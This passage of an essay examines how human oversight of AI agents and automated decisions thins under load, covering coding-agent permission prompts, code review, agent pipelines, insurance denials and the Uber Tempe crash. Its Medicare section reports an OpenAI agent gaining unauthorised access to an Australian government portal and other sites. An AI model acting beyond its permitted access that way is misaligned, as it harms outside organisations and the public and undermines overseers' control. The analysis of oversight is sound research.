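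According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that a sandbox cut permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84 per cent. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach, so the agent can act inside it without asking. The figure doesn't show that users judge the remaining prompts more carefully, and the approach works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. It would do little to reduce approvals for refunds, because the money has to leave the company.

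### A company that doubled its output

Software teams offer unusually good evidence on overloaded review because their systems record who reviewed what. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, colleagues comment on it or approve it, and someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

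He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their early 2025 level. That figure includes a company-wide upward trend, and the main estimate of the gain from AI use is 1.46 times. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

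The volume of pull requests mattered more to reviewers than its cause. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
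| Share with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Because total volume tripled, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by roughly 70 per cent, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before. This matches the direct finding by He and colleagues that the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Both results are consistent with Romanchuk and Bondar's assumption that H is more or less fixed. The additional pull requests were approved without comment, sent to AI reviewers or not reviewed by a human at all. The same shares imply that the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

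A developer who silently approves a change may have read it carefully and found nothing to say. About half of all pull requests received silent approval even before the surge. The figures also don't show a sudden collapse in reviewing, since reviewers with twice the load still commented on a fifth of the changes. But nobody knows how much spare capacity the reviewers had at the start, so the company may never have reached τ.

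There was no obvious sign of damage. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They seem to have been more active in general, rather than just fixing problems with the merged code.

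Human review may have been adding little that these measures capture, so the company lost little by reducing it. Or the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Either explanation would weaken the case for requiring human approval of every change, at least as a way of catching errors. The harm could also be slow to appear. Measuring reversals and quick fixes does not capture outages, hidden defects or code that is gradually becoming harder to maintain, and He and colleagues do not rule these out.

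The quality measures also depend partly on the review they are supposed to test. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and people were examining less of the code. A steady merge rate isn't reassuring if approval has become easier to get. The share of reversals can also fall because ordinary pull requests increase faster than reversals do. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reversals per developer had risen 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The figures are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about who is responsible, because a responsibility vacuum can exist even when every change turns out well.

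Review became thinner for all code, not just AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review. The AI-labelled changes received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merge.

In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests made by a person working with AI drew no review or comment from anyone except the contributor, and that these merged faster than other kinds. It also found that such changes received less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source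 AI projects are producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that the rates are far lower for accounts that run automated fleets of agents. Overload could explain these findings, but so could maintainers trusting the contributor or reading changes without leaving a comment or review.

### Approving an agent's next step

Developers also have to approve an agent's actions while it works. A coding agent may stop and ask for permission before it runs a command, changes a file or goes online, and these actions can do damage that never appears in the finished code.

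*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21 per cent said they often did so, and for using the internet or connected tools, 36 per cent did. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code that agents produce.

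Being careful in general doesn't seem to help much. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, against 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about risks didn't help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often did this, against 43 per cent of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

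These habits are self-reported, and the sample was not meant to represent all developers. Wu and colleagues also discarded 251 submissions because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can't judge a request if the prompt contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, the user lacks capacity because they lack access to the primary material, so slowing the agent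 down would not help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most approval prompts in products are similarly uninformative, showing a raw command on a single line.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people examined an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the task's importance, the possible consequences and time pressure. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from a tired user's approvals could turn them into a standing rule.

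Users who want fewer prompts may not have good alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, finds that the only alternative the products offer is often to have a language model review the actions instead, and that users may have little or no control over that model.

Users who approve actions automatically can still supervise the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have replaced approving each step with watching and intervening. That may be sensible if they can see the agent's mistakes and undo them.

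None of these figures measures how often AI laboratories' own staff approve work they haven't understood. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of output and of how often people intervene, but not of what staff understand. A developer might intervene because a program crashed, without having read it. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work. Anthropic's definition of "leads" requires a person to supervise, correct the course and approve the outputs, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could do all that without understanding the outputs.

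*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on approval in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review each one. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

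Setting rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who set them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action. The counts imply that about 60 per cent of the overreach succeeded in the first group and about 40 per cent in the second. The participants who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group.

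The people with fewer prompts did worse, which a simple theory of approval fatigue would not predict. This result is also a reason to be less hopeful that reviewers will judge hard cases well once software has removed the easy ones. The experiment involved only 18 actions, so people can approve things they shouldn't under a much lighter load than the one at the refund desk. However, the groups differed in several respects, and the decisions had no real consequences. Yan also varied the permission system and not the time available, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people judge when they are rushed. Testing Romanchuk and Bondar's threshold would require assigning reviewers at random to light and heavy loads, planting errors in their cases and counting how many they catch.

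Romanchuk and Bondar insist that reviewers under heavy load rely on proxy signals out of necessity, not bias. Yan's results suggest that ordinary misjudgement also plays a part. Motivation may matter too. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Extra motivation could help a reviewer who has six minutes and uses four seconds, but it can't give more time to a reviewer who has only 2.5 minutes.

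### Where the pressure goes

In He and colleagues' study, a company made writing code faster, which moved the pressure to the people who had to check it. This is pressure displacement, and whatever a reviewer does to relieve the pressure moves it again.

If the reviewer reads less, she keeps pace, but the risk of error passes to whoever depends on the result. At the refund desk, that is the company or the customer.

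If the reviewer relies on summaries or a second AI system, software does part of the checking. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more, and a pseudonymous colleague who says staff have little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read the output of another. These are individual remarks, but they show that some people who build AI systems now work this way. This kind of checking works badly when the summary misses the same things as the original, as the refund agent's summary would.

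Relying on AI may also weaken reviewers' skills. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average did not make them significantly faster. If the same happens to working reviewers, their capacity, H, could fall even if nobody leaves the team. This would support Romanchuk and Bondar's claim that capacity shrinks, although they attribute the decline to extra tests.

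Pressure on reviewers also causes delays for people who still want a careful reading. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90 per cent of merged pull requests went from first draft to merge. For those with a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and in 2026 it was still around 73. The figure for all merged pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more changes bypassed this kind of review. A manager who watched only the overall figure could have wrongly concluded that the delays were over.

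The reviewer can also pass cases to someone else. If each of the three people at the refund desk forwards every second refund to the warranty team, each has five minutes per remaining case, and the warranty team receives 36 extra cases an hour.

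## How unmade decisions pass to other teams, companies and the people affected

The 36 refunds an hour that go to the warranty team arrive with less information than the reviewers had. A reviewer can open the customer's emails, photographs and orders, but the warranty specialist gets a ticket that reads "€640, dishwasher, order confirmed, please check cover". She finds that the dishwasher on the order is under warranty and passes the ticket to the payments team, whose screen shows only an amount and a bank account. A clerk confirms that the account belongs to the customer and pays the refund.

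The specialist and the clerk were both right about what they checked. But "order confirmed" meant only that the order existed, and the specialist thought it meant somebody had matched the order to the complaint. The reviewer assumed the warranty team would look at the price.

Extra reviewers catch more errors only if they check the same thing. If three people each compare the price with the complaint and catch 80 per cent of mistakes, fewer than one mistake in a hundred gets past all three, provided they don't tend to miss the same ones. If each relies on the others and catches only 40 per cent, about 22 per cent get through, slightly more than one careful person would miss. In the dishwasher case nobody makes the comparison, so a fourth team that checked something else wouldn't help.

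### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

When an outcome involves many officials, Thompson preferred to judge each one separately, asking whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. An official is not excused simply because someone else would have done the same. Thompson found two common alternatives unsatisfactory. Holding the person at the top responsible may blame someone who had little to do with the outcome, and holding the whole group responsible ignores how differently its members contributed.

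On this approach, the payments clerk has a good excuse, because he couldn't have discovered the second dishwasher from his screen. The warranty specialist's excuse is weaker, since she could have asked what "confirmed" meant. The reviewer could have opened the orders herself, though lack of time may excuse her. The manager who designed the ticket also contributed, and was the only one who knew what each screen left out.

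Someone could work out who was responsible by reconstructing what each person could see, but a customer who has lost money can't do that. Bovens lists some simpler options: a forum can hold the organisation answerable as a single body, its head answerable for everyone, any member answerable for the whole, or each member answerable for their own part. The first suits the customer best because she doesn't need to know how the company works inside, but it does little to establish who should have looked at the price.

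The problem of many hands, in which one person's failure is hard to separate from everyone else's, differs from a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody has both the authority and the capacity to decide. If the reviewer had six minutes, she had both, and only the problem of many hands applies. Both problems occur if she had 2.5 minutes, because several people helped to pay a refund that nobody could judge.

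### Chains of agents

Suppose the company replaces these teams with AI agents for smaller refunds. One agent reads the complaint, a second finds the order, a third works out the amount and a fourth pays. The operations manager approved the arrangement in March. In June a customer writes that the dishwasher at her mother's flat leaks, and the first agent shortens this to "dishwasher leaks". The later agents don't receive the words "at her mother's flat", which distinguish this dishwasher from the other one.

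Besanson calls this layout a pipeline, and notes that agents in the middle may not see the full intent of the principal, the person on whose behalf the chain acts. Rules can get lost in the same way. A payment agent that receives only an amount and an account number cannot apply the rule "never refund more than the customer paid for the faulty item". Besanson's design therefore moves the check back to the last agent that has the information to make it. That is sensible, but the information may be wrong. The third agent would compare the refund with the wrong order, because that is the one it received, and the check would pass.

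Authority can also grow along a chain. If the payment agent's own credentials allow it to pay up to €5,000, a request from an agent with a €200 limit could lead to a €640 payment that no person approved. Besanson requires each agent to act only within the authority that everyone before it in the chain also has:

auth_k = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(p_k)

Here p₀ is the principal, p₁ to p_k are the agents in order, and ∩ gives the actions that all of them are allowed to take. Adding an agent can narrow the authority but never widen it, so the limit stays at €200. The rule does not prevent a €190 refund for the wrong appliance, because that amount is within everyone's limit.

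Besanson distinguishes "all-of" rules, which require every approver to authorise an action, from "any-of" rules, which require only one. He considers it unsafe for software to apply an any-of rule without disclosing it. The danger is greater if the approvers believe they are under an all-of rule. A finance officer who thinks the warranty team must also approve a payment may sign after a glance, and the software then pays on her signature alone. An all-of rule prevents payment on one signature, but three people may still all sign because each trusts the other two.

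Tracing a decision back to a person is even harder if the system summarises what each agent did. "Approved by operations manager" is accurate in that she approved the chain in March, but she never saw the June refund. Besanson would instead keep a branching record, with each agent's steps attached to the step that started them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly calls for one entry per handoff between agents. Such a record would let an investigator see where "at her mother's flat" disappeared, but it would not establish who had a duty to notice. Besanson's tests also used a simulated purchasing task, so they don't show how well people in a real office would trace a decision this way.

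There is little evidence on how often responsibility gets lost like this at work. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 computer-based job tasks. Their framework includes the risk that responsibility is spread too widely for workers to understand or contest a decision. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of scenarios from their own jobs, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5. That makes the scenarios useful for planning, but the events they describe may still rarely happen.

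### The Medicare incident

An agent's work can also affect an organisation that never agreed to deal with it. In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

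Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time, and the first event happened on 18 June in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves non-public files | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach in a review of past agent activity | OpenAI |
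| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox meant for security tips from the public | Nobody new, because the email goes unnoticed |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily sweep | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw and takes the portal offline | More agency executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
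| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs the responsible minister's advisers | The minister's office |
| 19 September | The minister's team informs the prime minister's office | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and another 29 to tell anyone in the Australian government. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

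More investigation might have changed OpenAI's view of how serious the breach was, but it is hard to see how it could have removed the need to tell Services Australia. The agency was also the party that could search its own logs and take the portal down. Four weeks is a long time to spend confirming one breach, even though OpenAI was going through billions of agent runs and a stream of false alarms would have wasted other people's time. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned it is better to inform people even with only partial information.

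The company then sent its warning to a public mailbox, where nobody opened it for about 35 hours. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, so during that time the agency's response depended on a daily inbox check.

Delays within the government are easier to defend. The cybersecurity team first had to establish that the warning was genuine, and the agency took the portal offline the day the team confirmed it. But staff had rated the incident "low" in impact, and they passed that rating on when they reported it to their superiors. The AI Safety Institute had obvious reasons to be interested, but heard only on the ninth day. That afternoon, someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute. The security chief said it had not, and that the initial effort had gone into verifying and containing the problem. The staffer then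 suggested telling the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised".

The government had also not decided whether to refer the matter to the police over possible crimes, and said in September that its inquiry would consider this. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's account, reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they left the police waiting for a report while the government was still considering whether to make one.

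Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, when the news broke, the deputy prime minister called the agents' contact with three other government sites "entirely normal". By October, however, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public. The company had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Each of them now has a task similar to Services Australia's, which took a team several days.

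OpenAI says it now monitors agents in real time during tests. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the company told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another case of improper access, which suggests that the earlier delay was avoidable.

In November the Australian federal government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review and said it would introduce AI legislation the following year. Until a law is in force, companies can decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of a breach, which OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In September the prime minister had promised to examine why the government's own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health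 portal* (2026). But the government published the review's recommendations without its findings, so the public still has no official account of who should have caught the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is only that the government "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty to report.

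Meta attributed a 2026 test incident to its partner's misconfiguration. That may well be the correct cause, but it doesn't settle who had to check the configuration before the test began. If a company hires a partner to run a test and assumes that the partner has isolated it properly, while the partner assumes that the company has approved the set-up, neither has decided that the test is safe to start. Baum and colleagues' general argument about responsibility implies that the partner's share would not reduce Meta's.

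### Claims denied in batches

The burden is heavier for a person with a medical bill than for OpenAI or Services Australia, which both have security teams. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system at the American health insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software checked whether the procedure on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis code. If it wasn't, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening a patient's file.

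Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or roughly 100 hours in total. A doctor who signs fifty at once may look at none of them, so the average doesn't show how long doctors spent looking at each claim.

PxDx is rule-based software, and Cigna has stressed that it involves no AI. The company called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that the review happens after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. A wrong denial at that stage doesn't stop a patient from getting a test, but it leaves the patient with the bill or the clinic unpaid.

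Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to proceed. The ruling addressed whether the allegations could support a legal claim and did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

A mismatch between codes may mean that the test was unnecessary, or that the patient's own doctor typed a vague code. Somebody has to read the medical record to find out which. If Cigna's doctor doesn't, the first person at the company to read it will be whoever handles the appeal, if the patient files one. According to ProPublica, a company document estimated that 5 per cent of patients would appeal. On that estimate, 95 of every 100 denials would stand without anyone at Cigna having read the patient's record.

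### Exceptions at the ration shop

In India's subsidised food programme, no one is clearly responsible for handling exceptions. In many states, households collecting grain at a ration shop must prove their identity through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. A machine checks a fingerprint against a central database and does not authorise the sale if the match fails. The system combines biometric matching with a fixed rule and involves no AI agent or language model.

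A fingerprint match can fail for an honest customer, because years of manual work can wear down fingerprints and the network may be unavailable. Official guidance therefore allows exceptions, such as a one-time code sent to a phone or an entry in a paper register. The shopkeeper often has to decide whether to make an exception, but he cannot correct the database and may be suspected of theft if he hands out grain that the machine did not record. The easiest thing for him is to tell the customer to come back another day. The household then has to make a second journey, travel to an enrolment centre, or go a month without its ration.

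Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar measured some of these effects in a randomised experiment in the state of Jharkhand, reported in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). Requiring biometric authentication did not by itself reduce the diversion of grain. It slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting rations, and it cut benefits by about 10 per cent for households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number.

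The state later used the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and reduced new deliveries accordingly. Diversion fell a great deal, but so did the amount that households received. Some shopkeepers may no longer have had the stock they should have had according to the records, and could pass the shortfall on to customers. The government had a good reason to stop paying for stolen grain, but its pressure on the shops fell partly on the people who depended on them.

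*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists Aadhaar exclusion among real-world failures in its chapter on data quality. Data quality explains why a fingerprint doesn't match, but whether the family eats that month depends on who has the power to make an exception and whether that person can safely use it.

### Volunteers who check machine-written reports

Volunteers often maintain open-source software, and anyone may propose changes to it. A contributor can ask a language model to find a security flaw, then send the model's answer to the project. The maintainers then have to determine whether the flaw exists, although the contributor could have tried to check this first by running the program.

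Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that about 20 per cent of that year's security reports were worthless AI-generated text, and that about 5 per cent of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. The project received roughly two reports a week, and each occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. Assuming three people and one hour each, the team spent about 60 person-hours for every real vulnerability it found this way.

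AI accounts for only part of this extra work, since by Stenberg's own figures most of the failed reports weren't obvious AI text. Until January 2026 the project also offered cash rewards, which attract people hoping for a payout whether or not they use a chatbot. AI can also help maintainers. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of suspected faults he had found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. As tools improve, the share of worthless reports should fall, but false reports that look convincing take longer to refute, and maintainers also have to read the correct ones, which can arrive in large numbers.

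Unlike a patient who receives a bill, volunteer maintainers can refuse work, by closing a report unread or banning its author. The harm then passes to careful contributors, whose reports may be closed along with the others, and to users of the software if one of those reports was correct.

### When the appeal is the first review

Companies and agencies can defend all this by pointing out that no process gets everything right the first time. Examining every claim in depth would be wasteful if most are straightforward. The person affected often knows something the reviewer doesn't, such as which dishwasher leaks, and has a reason to speak up. Courts rely on appeals for similar reasons, and a trial judge's ruling still counts as a decision even though someone can appeal it.

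The comparison with courts works only if somebody decided the case first. A trial judge hears the evidence and gives reasons, so an appeal is a second review. After a batch denial, an appeal is the first review, and it comes later and at the patient's expense. Batch denial also greatly shortens the queue for review. Suppose the refund desk refused all 72 cases an hour and invited customers to appeal. If 12 per cent did so, the three reviewers would have about nine cases an hour, well within their capacity of 30, and could give each one the full six minutes. Those appeals would be reviewed well, but the other 63 customers an hour would get neither a refund nor a review.

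It therefore matters who appeals, and in American health insurance very few people do. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers on the federal marketplace denied 19 per cent of in-network claims. Patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of those denials, and insurers reversed their decision in 44 per cent of the appeals.

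People appeal more often when they are still waiting for care. KFF also studied Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of American Medicare, where insurers often require approval before treatment. In 2023 insurers refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these refusals, and 81.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least partly. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

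The four-in-five figure does not apply to all refusals, most of which were probably correct. The inspector general of the US health department had doctors and coding experts examine a random sample of refusals from one week in 2019 for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). They found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The people who appeal tend to be those with strong cases or new documents. This is a point in favour of appeals, because they direct attention to the cases that most need it.

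About 2.8 million refusals in 2023 went uncontested. If even one in twenty of those was wrong, around 140,000 people were refused when they should have been approved.

Some people don't appeal because of the time and effort it takes. Roughly, a person gains from an appeal only if the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of winning exceeds the value of that time and effort. If an appeal takes a customer two hours that she values at €20 each, and she thinks she has an even chance of winning, an error below €80 isn't worth contesting. Someone who finds the forms hard to understand, or who has learned to expect a refusal, would rationally give up on much larger sums. In Michigan, many people accused by MIDAS never saw the notice, so they had almost no chance of appealing in time, however easy an appeal would have been.

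In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that researchers studying human oversight usually focus on the professional who operates the system and pay less attention to whether the person subject to the decision can question it. Ji also draws on philosophical work that treats recourse as a dependable ability to reverse unfavourable decisions in a range of circumstances. By that standard, a high success rate among the few who appeal isn't enough, because a patient who is too ill to fill in a form needs that ability as much as one with a persistent doctor.

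Appeals also miss errors that benefit the person who could report them. The customer who receives €180 too much for her dishwasher is unlikely to complain. A company that learns about its mistakes only from appeals will therefore hear about underpayments but not overpayments, and may adjust its agent in the wrong direction.

An organisation can find out how many wrong decisions go uncontested by having someone read the files of a random sample of cases, including those without an appeal, as the inspector general did.

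## How blame settles on the reviewer, and how reviewers come to feel less responsible

Suppose the appliance company samples its paid refunds in this way and finds the €640 dishwasher payment. The file contains the name of the reviewer who clicked "approve", but not the names of the manager who set the workload or the team that designed a screen that shows only one order. The company gives the reviewer a written warning.

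Other people can blame a reviewer for more than she controlled. A reviewer can also feel less responsible for a decision because software proposed it, which is close to what Bandura called displacement of responsibility. The two are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. A reviewer might accept a warning for approving an overpayment but feel little responsibility for it, because the AI agent picked the amount. Or she might feel responsible for an overpayment that nobody else notices.

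### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb blame, except that this protects the technology. People continue to think that the system is sound and that its operator is at fault.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the clogged pipe that started the accident had been causing problems for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

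In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft of the same model.

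Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so anything that goes wrong after that can only count as the pilot's failure. By the same standard, the refund agent works correctly as long as it shows each large refund to a reviewer, whatever amount it proposes.

Not every accident produces a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and that the machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. The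 refund reviewer is in a weaker position than the technicians because her approval is on file, the agent did roughly what its designers intended, and her best excuse, that the screen hid the second order, will come out only if somebody investigates.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators are blamed in this way. She accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. A person can therefore deserve some blame and still be a moral crumple zone, if they receive much more blame than their share of control would justify.

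### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at 45 miles an hour and was roughly 110 metres away. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had deactivated Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and its own system left emergency braking to the operator, Vasquez, who had been looking down towards her phone. Vasquez looked up about one second before the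 impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had not adequately recognised or addressed this risk, and the NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Streetsblog USA, citing Bloomberg, reports that five months before Herzberg's death, Uber had cut its test drivers from two per car to one.

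People began assigning blame long before the investigation ended. Elish records that Tempe's police chief soon told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charging the backup driver. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County. In a short letter, Polk (2019) said, without giving reasons, that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She also thought that the video of the collision probably misrepresented events, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

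Polk wrote in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. She had access to the NTSB's preliminary findings on the braking, which were already public, but the detailed criticism of Uber's safety culture came later. Her decision also removed the conflict of interest, and the case went back to the original office, which had only the driver left to consider.

That office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Newsday (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, after which her felony could become a misdemeanour. The authorities said she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone with a messaging program that Uber employees used. They also argued that Uber should share the blame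 for sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019), but prosecutors never charged the company.

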